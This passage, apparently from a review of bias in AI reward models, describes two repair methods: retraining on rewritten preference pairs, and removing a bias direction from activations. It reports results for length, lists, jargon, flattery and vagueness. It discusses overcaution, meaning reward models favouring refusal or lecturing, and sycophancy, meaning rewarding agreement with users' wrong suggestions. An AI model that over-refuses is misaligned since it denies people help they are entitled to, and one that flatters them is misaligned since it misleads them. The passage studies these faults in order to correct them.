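A small share of human labels probably can't correct a systematic error. Suppose a fixed prompt labels every request like the grandmother's as unsafe, while people would label 40% of such requests unsafe. If 2.5% of the labels come from people, 98.5% of the student's training labels for these requests will still be "unsafe". The same human labels would probably be more useful for checking the labeller before training. Bhatt and Ivanova needed only about 100 labelled questions to estimate a correction to a model's scores.

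### Repairs to reward models

If a reward model has already learned a bias, a developer can train it further on examples that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took preference pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response with that feature. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen response to the rewritten one, mixing in ordinary preference pairs to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

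On average over the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people preferred a response with the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

The repair failed in two cases that the average does not show. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the repair, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. The new pairs still pushed the models away from both, so they overcorrected. A developer who suspects that few-shot examples have taught a reward model to favour lectures should therefore first measure how often people prefer the lecturing response.

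This is one of the few repairs checked against human preferences, although the features were mostly stylistic and did not come from exemplars. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the repaired models.

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activations without retraining it. To find the direction that represents length, for example, they gave the model short and long versions of correct answers and subtracted the average activations for the short ones from those for the long ones. If $h$ is the activation for a new response and $u$ is that direction scaled to length one, the repair removes the part of $h$ that lies along $u$:

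$$h'=h-(u^{\top}h)\,u$$

The reward model then computes its score from $h'$. The repair reduced an older model's preference for long answers and the penalty that several newer models gave them, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length. The repair also reduced the penalty for correct answers that expressed uncertainty and, in three of the five models, the bias towards particular answer positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repair and 69.3% to 70.1% afterwards.

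Fein and colleagues came close to a downstream test by having the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each school mathematics problem. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a chatbot with the repaired scores, and most of their tests used questions with a known correct answer.

When Fein and colleagues tried the repair on flattery, they could not stop the models from rewarding agreement with a user's wrong suggestions without reducing the reward for agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Excessive caution may be just as hard to remove. Refusal is the right response to only some requests, so removing a general preference for it could make a reward model score help more highly both with the grandmother's email account and with reading a sister's texts.
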